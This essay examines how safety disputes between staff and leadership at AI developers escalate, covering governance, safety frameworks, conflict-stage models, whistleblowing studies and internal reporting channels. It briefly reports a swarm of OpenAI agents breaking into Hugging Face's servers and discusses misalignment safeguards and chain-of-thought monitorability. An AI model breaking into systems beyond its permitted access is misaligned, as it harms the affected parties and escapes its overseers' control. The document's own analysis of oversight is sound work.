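# How safety disputes inside AI developers escalate, and how to tell when dialogue has failed

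## The people in a safety dispute, and what they disagree about

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, employ people to find, measure or reduce the harm those systems could do. These safety staff test models before release, study whether a model might act against its makers' intentions, and design the controls around it. They work for executives who also have to ship products and watch competitors, and the two groups sometimes disagree. Most disagreements end with someone changing a plan, or losing the argument and getting on with the work. A few involve reorganisations, appeals to the board, dismissals and public resignations.

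### Who decides

A developer's leadership is the executives who decide on training, release, budgets and employment. An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company makes release decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, reads the test results for each major model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model and which remaining risks to accept. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

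Leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The group can therefore hear a safety concern, but only the board can overrule the chief executive. When the company made the committee independent in 2024, under the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* said that leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the committee sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Directors who hear about a model mainly from the executives they are supposed to check can miss what those executives leave out. Employees can partly make up for this, because any of them may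 report a suspected breach of the framework and may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation.

Anthropic has different checks, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rules the company adopted in February 2026. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and outside reviewers check each year whether the company followed its main procedures. Staff with regular clearance can read unredacted risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, must approve a risk report only when the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from rivals' models. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board's approval for every model above a certain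 capability level.

Outside evaluators have no vote at either company, but they can investigate and publish within the limits of their contracts. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, under which their staff would work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access to its systems and staff. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

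### Why the rules leave room for judgement

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the developer continues training it or releases it. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed. In its framework, OpenAI tracks three dangerous abilities (help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the acceleration of AI research) and describes a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. Staff set warning scores in advance, run automated tests, and send the results to the advisory group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.

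The scores alone do not determine the finding, which OpenAI writes also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a requirement stated without a numerical threshold.

Some of this vagueness reflects real uncertainty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which measures will then make it safe, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Some of the vagueness comes from competition. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. In February 2026,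 Anthropic dropped language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, arguing that a careful company that stops alone lets careless ones take the lead.

Williams and Freund report a second argument for the change. Because crossing a threshold could force a pause, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. This argument applies to every framework whose thresholds trigger burdensome measures, because the people who judge the evidence know what will follow from each answer. Williams and Freund conclude, with some reluctance, that an honest weaker promise is better than a strong one the company would not keep.

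An argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, was about how to read one clause in the company's safety framework. In February 2026 it became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Outside experts alleged that the company had not put in place the safeguards the framework required against misalignment (the model itself acting against its makers' intentions). Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that those safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone over long periods, which the company said the model had not shown. Both readings have a basis in the text. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in a table column describing the risk, but the next column, which lists the safeguards, includes no such condition in its requirement for large-scale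 internal use.

The rules can also change during an argument. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI thought that its model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that the model had met the threshold and described stronger safeguards for release. So a researcher can claim that the company is breaking its own rules, and an executive can deny it, without either of them lying.

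### Five kinds of dispute

Some disputes are about whether a model has been tested enough to release or, more broadly, whether the whole effort should slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

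Other disputes concern staff and computing power, since safety research competes with products for the same chips. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. When he resigned in 2024, he complained that the team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI closed the team and described this as integrating its members more deeply across the company's research.

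A newer kind of dispute concerns model designs that are harder to monitor. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this record the chain of thought. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading that record. Some possible designs would let a model reason for longer while writing down less. In August 2026, Mikita Balesni and other OpenAI staff proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that keep people from seeing the record, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

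People at OpenAI disagreed that same summer about how much access to give outsiders, after a swarm of the company's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, came in to investigate. The safety researcher Tomek Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

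Disputes over military use draw in employees well beyond the safety teams. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

The subject of a dispute affects where staff can take it. At OpenAI, a dispute over whether a model is ready has a formal route, from the advisory group to the chief executive and the board. The *Preparedness Framework* has no comparable procedure for choosing a model's architecture or accepting a military contract, and it leaves the use of outside testers largely to the company's discretion. So Balesni posted a related proposal in a Slack channel that included the chief scientist, and discussed his own proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Without a set procedure, it is also harder to tell later whether anyone gave a proper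 answer.

People who fear AI can be found on both sides of these disputes. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. The stated positions at OpenAI on monitorability are close. In a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that preserving monitorability takes "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". On the staff side, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also called for coordination across the industry in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, but added that OpenAI and other developers should not go ahead with anything that reduces monitorability further while they rely on it for safety. The remaining disagreement seems to be over whether one company should hold back before the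 others have agreed to.

### What each side holds

Leadership controls decisions, budgets and jobs. It also controls much of the information, since it decides who may see a design and who may discuss it outside the company.

Staff have scarce skills and technical knowledge that executives need and cannot easily replace. Korbak, for example, had worked on why Astra-class models were becoming harder to monitor, and was METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. Staff can also leave or speak publicly. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that public criticism works partly because companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people.

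One person's resignation can give others an occasion to speak up. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, Marks and the company's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly confirmed some of what he had written while they still worked there. But a researcher can resign only once, and a large company can usually absorb the loss. A threat to resign by nearly all the staff is harder to withstand, but it need not favour caution. In the 2023 board crisis at OpenAI, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors who had removed Sam Altman as chief executive reinstate him and resign.

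Leadership has interests of its own that deserve weight. One is protecting trade secrets, which concerns Anthropic as well as OpenAI. When Anthropic gave METR "employee-like access" in 2026, it told employees to share information freely except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking. Another is preventing theft by spies, and the safety frameworks themselves call for secrecy to prevent it. OpenAI requires controls against internal and external adversaries for its High-level models, and limits access to people who need it. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, human or AI. Many safety researchers want these protections, which also make it harder for them to show an outsider what worries them.

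Speed matters too. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had set it back relative to competitors, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Somebody also has to be able to end a debate. If every objector could hold up a release until satisfied, the company would never release anything, including safety fixes.

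A particular appeal to secrecy or competition may still be unsound. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which gave their executives commercial reasons not to slow down.

### What it means for dialogue to work

Dialogue is working when a concern reaches someone who can change the decision, that person gives a reasoned answer, new evidence can reopen the question, and the person who raised the concern suffers no harm for doing so. Leadership may properly overrule its staff, so losing an argument does not show that dialogue has broken down.

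Suppose a tester, Dana, finds that a new model gives better help with a dangerous laboratory procedure than the last one, and asks for a three-week delay. The head of research reads her results and has a second team repeat her tests. He writes back that the improvement is real, but the launch will go ahead on time because the model still fails at the two steps where amateurs get stuck and a filter will block the topic. He adds that he will reconsider if the filter lets dangerous requests through in the first week. Dana still thinks he is wrong, but she goes on to run the tests for the next model. The dialogue has worked even though she did not get the delay.

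It would have gone worse if her manager had only promised to pass the message on, or if the reply had been that the decision was final. Even then, one unanswered message during launch week is weak evidence that dialogue has failed. It has failed when one or more of the conditions is repeatedly missing, so that talking can no longer settle the dispute.

The first three conditions tend to leave evidence, such as a message, a reply or a second round of tests. The fourth is harder to judge, because retaliation means harming an employee for raising a concern, and that depends on the employer's motive. If Dana loses her job two months later, the company may have punished her, or it may have had an unrelated reason. The law forbids retaliation for some reports of wrongdoing or danger, called protected disclosures, but a disagreement about how much testing is enough may not qualify.

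Dana's colleagues will draw their own conclusions in the meantime. A chilling effect occurs when colleagues stop speaking up because of what happened to someone who did. It depends on what they believe about the dismissal, whatever the true reason was. Korbak and colleagues, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, allege that their former co-workers are now afraid to speak. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and has never fired anyone for raising concerns, which could be true even if their former co-workers are afraid.

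## How conflicts at work move from one stage to the next

A conflict escalates when one side switches from argument to pressure, or applies more pressure than before. Disagreement alone is not escalation. Dana, the tester who asked the head of research for a delay and was refused, could think he was wrong for years while both of them behaved well. The conflict would escalate if he took her off the next model, or if she organised her colleagues against the launch.

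### Glasl's nine stages

Friedrich Glasl, an Austrian economist who also advised organisations on conflict, divides escalation into nine stages. According to Smyth's *Escalation and Mindfulness*, he drew them from his research and consulting and meant them as a diagnostic tool. Thresholds separate the stages, and people can sometimes stop themselves from crossing one.

In stages one to three, both sides can still win. At stage one, according to Das Goetheanum's *Nine Stages Down*, opinions clash and begin to harden, but the people involved do not yet see this as a conflict. At stage two they debate, and each side looks for ways to persuade the other, applies some pressure, and starts to think in black and white. At stage three they stop talking and try to get their way through action, and sympathy for the other side fades. In an AI company, an executive might set the launch date before a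 safety team's question is answered, or the team might withhold a test report that the executive needs.

In stages four to six, one side can win only if the other loses. At stage four, both sides try to build coalitions, and beating the opponent matters more than the original issue. At stage five, each side tries to make the other lose face, by which Glasl means losing moral credibility, and trust disappears. At stage six, they make threats. A full threat has a demand, a penalty, and some proof that the person making it can carry it out. For example, the staff letter in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis combined a demand with a threat of mass resignation, and it had enough signatures to make the threat believable.

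In stages seven to nine, both sides lose. At stage seven, people accept some damage to themselves as long as the other side suffers more. They also stop seeing their opponents as human beings and see them only as objects to be rid of, according to an analysis on the peace-research website Irenees. At stage eight, each side tries to destroy the other, and at stage nine, each will accept its own ruin to do so.

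Glasl recommends different kinds of outside help for overlapping ranges of stages. The later the stage, the less the help depends on the parties' willingness to cooperate. Mediation suits stages one to three. Process guidance, in which an outsider manages how the parties deal with each other, suits stages three to five, and a more therapeutic form of it suits stages four to six. A go-between can help at stages five to seven, and an arbitrator or a court at stages six to eight. By stages seven to nine, somebody has to step in by force.

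In Glasl's account, people stop talking at stage three, while both sides can still win and mediation can still help. A company that goes ahead with a launch instead of answering a question has replaced words with deeds, but it can still answer the question. The school publisher NDLA teaches in *Conflict Resolution* that conflicts at this level are relatively easy to settle by getting the two people to communicate.

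Critics call the model too deterministic, because real conflicts do not follow a fixed sequence. *On Stages of Conflict Escalation* (Allwood and Ahlsén, 2015) compared it with four other models and found that they differed in the number and content of their stages. Most ended in something close to violence, and only one, by Eric Brahm, included de-escalation and a settlement. Allwood and Ahlsén then studied televised political debates from Germany, Italy and the United States and found a different sequence of six stages, which ran from a calm opening through accusation and counterattack to a shouting match that one side won. They concluded that there is no single correct number of stages, because different kinds of conflict go through different ones.

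A dispute between a researcher and her employer is less evenly matched than most of the conflicts these models describe, and it can go from debate to dismissal in an afternoon. *Conflict Phases* (2010) distinguishes the scope of a conflict (how many people and groups take part) from its intensity. Staff can usually widen a dispute, for example by collecting signatures, more easily than they can intensify it, whereas an employer can intensify it sharply by punishing one person.

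### Speaking, staying quiet and leaving

Glasl describes what two sides do to each other, while Albert Hirschman focused more on why an unhappy member of an organisation speaks up, keeps quiet or leaves. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* starts from the observation that firms and other organisations sometimes get worse and need a signal that makes them recover. When customers or members leave (exit), managers get a signal but don't learn what went wrong. People who speak up (voice) can explain the problem, but doing so takes effort and can get them into trouble.

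Exit and voice affect each other. Managers take a complaint more seriously when they know the person complaining could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its strongest critics. A safety researcher with offers from three rival companies therefore has more influence than one with none, but is also more likely to leave instead of continuing to object. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is an attachment that makes people put off leaving and try for longer to change things from inside.

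Hirschman also noted that people cannot escape an organisation's failures by leaving if those failures harm everybody. Unlike a customer who switches toaster brands, a researcher who leaves over a dangerous model is still exposed to the harm if the company releases it, so she still has reason to care what the company does. This can keep people in their jobs for a long time. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign, and argued that such people can always tell themselves that things would be worse without them.

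Simple arithmetic, which is not Hirschman's own, shows how the choice between speaking and silence can change. Suppose that an employee speaks when

chance of success × benefit > chance of punishment × loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nobody replies to Dana. She values the delay at 100 and puts the harm of being punished at 60. At first she estimates a 0.3 chance that speaking up will work and a 0.2 chance that someone will punish her for it. The expected benefit is 30 and the expected loss is 12, so she speaks up. After two ignored messages, she lowers her estimate of success to 0.1 and raises her estimate of punishment to 0.3. The expected benefit is now 10 and the expected loss is 18, so she keeps quiet.

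Most of that change comes from lost hope. Even if Dana had thought punishment no more likely than before, she would have compared 10 with 12 and kept quiet. If she had become more afraid but stayed just as hopeful, she would have compared 30 with 18 and kept speaking up. A manager can therefore silence a team without threatening anyone, just by failing to answer the concerns it raises.

Dana may be staying silent only with that manager. Suppose she thinks that going to a board member has a 0.4 chance of success and a 0.5 chance of getting her punished. Her expected gain is then 40 and her expected loss is 30, so she writes to the board even though she has given up on her manager. To him, the argument seemed to have died down before it reappeared two levels above him.

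*Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) describes an experiment that fits the general idea. Mansbach and Bachner gave Israeli nurses written cases of possible harm to patients and found that the nurses became less willing to report at each further step. But the arithmetic assumes that people can roughly foresee what will happen to them, which is doubtful. Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers for a study published in 1999 and found that they had almost never predicted the consequences accurately. Many had become whistleblowers practically by accident, after telling a manager about a problem and expecting the manager to fix it.

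Punishment could then backfire. Rothschild and Miethe found that attempts to discredit or retaliate against employees often turned them into determined opponents who wanted to clear their names as well as correct the original wrong. In the example, this would raise the benefit Dana sees in speaking. Given her later, more pessimistic estimates, that benefit would have to rise from 100 to more than 180 before she spoke again. That is a large increase, but a false accusation might be enough to cause it.

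### What employees do after the first warning

Researchers usually count telling one's own manager about wrongdoing as whistleblowing, along with going to a regulator or a newspaper. For a long time they studied it mainly as a single decision about whether to speak up. A few studies have instead followed people through repeated attempts to raise a concern, and the most detailed numbers come from Public Concern at Work, a British charity that began running a confidential advice line for workers in 1993.

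Public Concern at Work's *Whistleblowing* (2013), a study by the charity and the University of Greenwich, covers 1,000 cases from that line, dating from August 2009 to December 2010. The researchers worked from notes advisers made during the calls. To develop a common method, one person from each organisation independently sorted the same 90 cases and they compared their answers. The charity's researcher then coded the full set. Of the 1,000 callers, 868 had already raised their concern and 132 only intended to.

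Of the 868 people who had raised their concern, 44% had done so once, 39% twice, 14% three times and 3% four times. Most started with their line manager and then tried someone more senior or more independent.

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who made the attempt | 868 | 483 | 141 |
| Went to a line manager | 52% | 14% | 3% |
| Went to higher management | 22% | 33% | 16% |
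| Used a formal grievance procedure | 4% | 14% | 25% |
| Went to a regulator | 4% | 11% | 21% |
| Said that nothing was being done | 74% | 63% | 44% |
| Reported an investigation | 20% | 31% | 52% |

The last two rows cover only the callers whose notes included what had happened to the problem: 637 after the first attempt, 309 after the second and 71 after the third. Callers went outside the organisation less often than the usual picture of a whistleblower suggests. Even at the third attempt, 60% stayed inside, and only four of the 868 went to the media first.

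People who kept trying were more likely to get an investigation, but also more likely to face a formal penalty. Among callers who described how management had treated them, the share reporting formal penalties short of dismissal rose from 33% after the first attempt to 50% after the third, while the share reporting informal treatment, such as ostracism or closer monitoring, fell from 22% to 6%.

A third attempt may not cause either result. People who try three times may have better evidence, more serious concerns or worse relations with their managers than those who stop after one. The number of attempts recorded also depends partly on when people called the charity. Over three quarters first called after they had raised the concern, or decided to raise it, once or twice, and the charity learned the final outcome for the whistleblower in only 62 cases. Many callers probably tried again later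 without telling the charity.

A similar doubt applies to Public Concern at Work's finding that 60% of callers reported no response from management, good or bad. The charity's advisers were taking notes to give advice, and may not have written down every reply. The charity took the figure mostly as a sign that managers had ignored the callers.

Vandekerckhove and Phillips examined the same 868 cases in more detail, so their paper is not an independent test. They found that 56% of people had raised their concern more than once. The average was 1.74 times, counting at most four attempts per person. People generally made two or even three attempts inside the organisation before going outside, if they went outside at all. Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that employees look for a more independent listener each time. This describes the pattern better than a simple switch from loyal insider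 to public critic, since a more independent listener can also be someone inside, such as an internal auditor or a compliance officer.

In *Submission to the Call for Evidence on The Whistleblowing Framework*, Vandekerckhove and James (2013) used the cases to argue that reporting to a regulator works better than reporting to others. That is plausible, but people with stronger cases may be more willing to approach a regulator.

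Studies from other countries, using other methods, give some support to the general pattern. In two surveys of Australian public servants, Donkin and colleagues found that 97% of whistleblowing began inside the organisation and 90% stayed there. A Norwegian study by Skivenes and Trygstad found that 36% of whistleblowers had to report again after getting no improvement or explanation. In *The whistleblower stages model in British National Health Service Inquiries*, Powell (2021) reviewed official inquiry reports published since 2001 and also found that most people reported internally first and that the process was often long and untidy.

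None of this work was about AI developers, and only 12 of the 1,000 British callers worked in science or technology. The sample leans towards cases that went badly, as Vandekerckhove and Phillips acknowledge, because someone whose manager listens has little reason to phone an advice line. The researchers also could not check whether the callers were right about the wrongdoing. We therefore cannot use the British figures to estimate how often safety concerns at OpenAI or Google go unanswered. But the figures make it likely that an employee who eventually talks to a journalist has already raised the concern with several people inside the company, and an investigator should look for those earlier attempts.

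### Six stages of a safety dispute

Some researchers have also tried to put the employer's reactions in order. In 1974 O'Day described how managers intimidate employees who push for reform. They first deny that there is a problem, then isolate the employee, then attack his or her reputation, and finally force the person out. But Dworkin and Baucus examined 33 legal cases of people fired for whistleblowing, and Smith later observed that hardly any had gone through O'Day's sequence. In the cases Dworkin and Baucus presented, managers had fired the person at once.

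With that warning in mind, the known disputes between safety staff and leadership at AI developers can be sorted into six stages:

1. Concern answered. Leadership accepts or rejects the concern and gives its reasons, as in Dana's original case.
2. Procedure changed. Leadership alters how the company will settle the question, for instance by moving it to another committee, rewriting a safety standard, shortening the time for tests or limiting who may take part.
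3. Standing reduced. The person or team raising the concern stays at the company but loses staff, computing power, information, or a place in the meetings that matter.
4. Appeal over leadership's head. Staff take the dispute to the board, to colleagues across the company, or to outsiders such as regulators and journalists.
5. Sanction. The company investigates, disciplines or dismisses someone involved in the dispute.
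6. Breakdown. The two sides no longer expect to settle anything by talking. Staff may resign or go to court, and each side gives the public its own account of what happened.

The stages are based on what people visibly do, because outsiders can seldom establish what anyone intended. An innocent action and a hostile one can therefore belong to the same stage. A new committee may give safety staff a better hearing than they had before, or it may take the decision away from the only people who objected. An investigation may concern a real leak. Placing an event at stage two or stage five only describes what happened, and any claim about motive needs separate evidence.

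These steps loosely match Glasl's stages of conflict. A concern that gets an answer belongs to his stages of tension and debate. If leadership changes a procedure or reduces someone's standing instead of answering, that can match his stage of acting instead of talking. An appeal to colleagues or the press builds a coalition, and dismissals often come with accusations that damage someone's credibility. His last stages have no close counterpart, since a handful of researchers cannot destroy a large company and seldom want to, and most would like it to be more careful.

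The order of the stages is a way of arranging the cases, and nobody has tested whether disputes generally follow it. Some disputes skip stages. In the British study, 71 callers reported that their employer had dismissed them after they raised a concern once, whether or not they had gone over anyone's head. Stages can also happen at the same time, as when one reorganisation moves a decision to a new group and breaks up the team that advised on it. Disputes can go backwards too, as the one over Project Maven at Google did when it had reached stage four and the company gave the protesters much of what they wanted.

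The two sides may also disagree about which stage they have reached. Allwood and Ahlsén's definition of conflict requires only one party to believe that the parties' interests are incompatible. OpenAI's explanation for closing the Superalignment team describes a change of procedure at most, while Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, could reasonably see the closure as a loss of standing.

This difference affects what each side thinks would help. An executive who believes the company is still having an ordinary debate will offer another meeting. A researcher who has lost her budget and two of her colleagues may want someone with the authority to overrule that executive, and may see another meeting as one more way of putting her off.

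## Raising a concern inside the company, and changing the procedure

Most safety concerns start in an ordinary meeting or message, and developers would like to settle them there. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says that such concerns are "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels", because judging them requires a lot of context. Formal channels matter when an employee has tried this without resolving the concern, or does not trust her manager with it.

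### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI sorts formal reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff can take one to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, where they can exchange messages anonymously. Compliance runs the line, which OpenAI opened in April 2024, according to its web page introducing the policy.

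Compliance then consults experts on the subject and tries to establish whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, it can close the matter. If not, it can take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance does not itself decide whether the model is dangerous, and OpenAI writes that this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

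Under OpenAI's policy, someone who reports misconduct can expect more than someone who raises a safety concern, for which the policy includes no comparable timetable. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case to an investigator, who interviews people and gathers documents. If the complaint was about retaliation, OpenAI may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

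How an employee words a concern can therefore decide how the company handles it. OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as a safety concern, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. In the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, an employee who thought the company had misread a clause would have had a safety concern. To report misconduct and ask for an investigation, she would have had to accuse executives of knowingly ignoring the clause.

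Suppose Dana had gone to the Integrity Line after the head of research refused her request for a delay. Compliance would probably have found that the right person had made the decision and that he had her results and a second team's tests when he made it. That would have been fair in her case, but Compliance could reach the same finding about an executive who had all the facts and chose badly. OpenAI acknowledges this limit, warning that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's satisfaction because people can disagree about safety in good faith.

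The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It called the policy the most comprehensive published by any leading developer and found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of its 13 recommendations. But it found no information about appeals, and no direct route to the board's committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome. It also could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department and the executives. The review assessed the written policy, and OpenAI may do more in practice.

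### Anthropic's narrower channel, and Google's unpublished one

Anthropic's published channel is for reporting breaches of its own safety framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff can send a report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must also be able to send it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

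On paper, this gives the employee an investigation that OpenAI does not promise for a safety concern. One weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions about models and interprets the policy in doubtful cases, so an employee who thinks the officer has misread a rule would do better to choose another recipient. The channel also leaves out some violations of law and other kinds of misconduct, as AIWI points out in its review of Anthropic's reporting policy. Anthropic handles those under policies it had not published.

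An employee who disagrees with a decision but cannot point to a broken rule can instead object when Anthropic drafts a risk report, its regular assessment of the dangers of its models. Anthropic asks staff to point out weak methods and missing evidence in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback with the draft and make their decision. They then pass the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, even if they rejected it.

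Fewer people can now base that criticism on an unredacted risk report. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, instead of with everyone who has regular clearance. Other cleared staff see minimally redacted versions. Anthropic said some material was sensitive enough to restrict further, especially as the company grew.

According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies as of January 2026. Google may have good channels, but an outsider cannot look up who would receive Dana's report there or whether she could appeal.

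### How a nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more elaborate procedure for employees who think it has got a technical, legal or policy question wrong. It calls such an objection a differing professional opinion. An employee normally talks to managers first. If that fails, she files a written statement of the agency's position, her own view, the likely consequences if the agency does not adopt it, and some alternatives. The NRC's directive on the programme (2023) then lays down these steps:

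1. A programme manager decides within 10 business days whether to accept the filing, and must explain a refusal. The manager may spend another 10 days looking for an informal solution.
2. The agency sets up a panel within 10 business days, normally with three members, including one from a list the employee may supply. The chair cannot be her boss or her boss's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who worked on the disputed position.
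3. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and reports within 75 business days. It is not supposed to consider her qualifications or motives.
4. The head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, decides within 30 business days. The panel's advice is not binding, but the decision must give reasons in enough detail for an independent reader to follow.
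5. The employee has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. They aim to answer within 77 business days.

The time limits are goals, and managers can extend them. The first four steps add up to 135 business days, and an appeal can bring the total to 227, or more than ten months.

One case gives an idea of the pace. An employee objected to the way NRC staff were closing a reactor safety question known as Generic Safety Issue 191. In November 2008 Leeds, the director of the reactor regulation office, appointed three people to review the objection (Leeds 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). By July 2009 he was giving his views on the employee's appeal, according to the list of documents the NRC released in 2010.

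| | OpenAI: safety concern | Anthropic: suspected breach of its framework | NRC: differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Programme manager |
| Main question | Did the right people decide, with enough information? | Did the company break its own rules? | Is the agency's position right? |
| Who examines it | Compliance, with experts | The company; investigator not specified | A panel, with one member from the employee's list if she supplies one |
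| Reply to the employee | Outcome "to the extent appropriate" | Not specified in the framework | Written decision with reasons |
| Time limit | None stated | "Promptly" | Goal of 135 business days |
| Appeal | None described | None described in the framework | To the top of the agency |

The main difference is that an NRC panel examines whether the employee is right about the technical question, while neither AI company promises her such a review. The NRC's procedure also nearly guarantees two conditions of working dialogue, because someone with authority must give a reasoned answer and can reopen the matter on significant new information.

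The NRC's process does less to ensure that nobody suffers for speaking up. The NRC bans reprisals, but it was concerned enough to commission a study of reprisal and chilling effects, which it completed in 2018. Improving the process was still on the agenda when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff in June 2025.

An AI developer could not copy the procedure unchanged. A review lasting 135 business days takes about six months, and a company may have released another model by then. The NRC also has no rival that might release first. The procedure covers only positions the NRC has already adopted. Objections to a draft go through a separate non-concurrence process, which better fits a dispute about a planned launch.

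A company could use a smaller version, in which two or three people from other teams report within a week and the executive answers in writing. It would have to decide in advance whether to delay the launch until they report. The NRC makes senior officials responsible for acting on filings that appear to involve an immediate danger. A developer could similarly delay only launches whose possible harm is severe and hard to reverse.

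### When leadership changes the procedure

The second stage of a dispute is a change of procedure, which may or may not address the concern that prompted it. Suppose Dana's tests take three weeks and keep turning up problems just before a launch. The head of research could have her start earlier. He could also cut the tests to one week, move the approval to the head of product, or raise the score at which a model counts as dangerous. Any of these changes could end the arguments about launch dates.

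Dana can judge which change to the procedure answers her concern by considering what would have happened with the last problem she found if that change had already been in place. If she had started earlier, the head of research would have heard about the problem in time to fix it. A one-week test might have missed it, the head of product might have been less willing to delay, and under a higher threshold the problem would not have counted. With any of these last three changes, there would have been less to argue about, but the model would have been just as dangerous.

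A looser rule can still be a better one. Perhaps testers found nothing useful in two of the three weeks, or somebody had guessed at the old threshold. Anyone judging the change has to check the reasons for it against the purpose of the tests, and Anthropic makes this easier than most companies do by publishing a log of changes to its framework.

In October 2024, for example, it changed the trigger for a full round of tests on a model from three months of accumulated improvements to six. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often, leaving them less time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Testers themselves might want this kind of change. One way to check this explanation would be to see whether the later rounds were more thorough.

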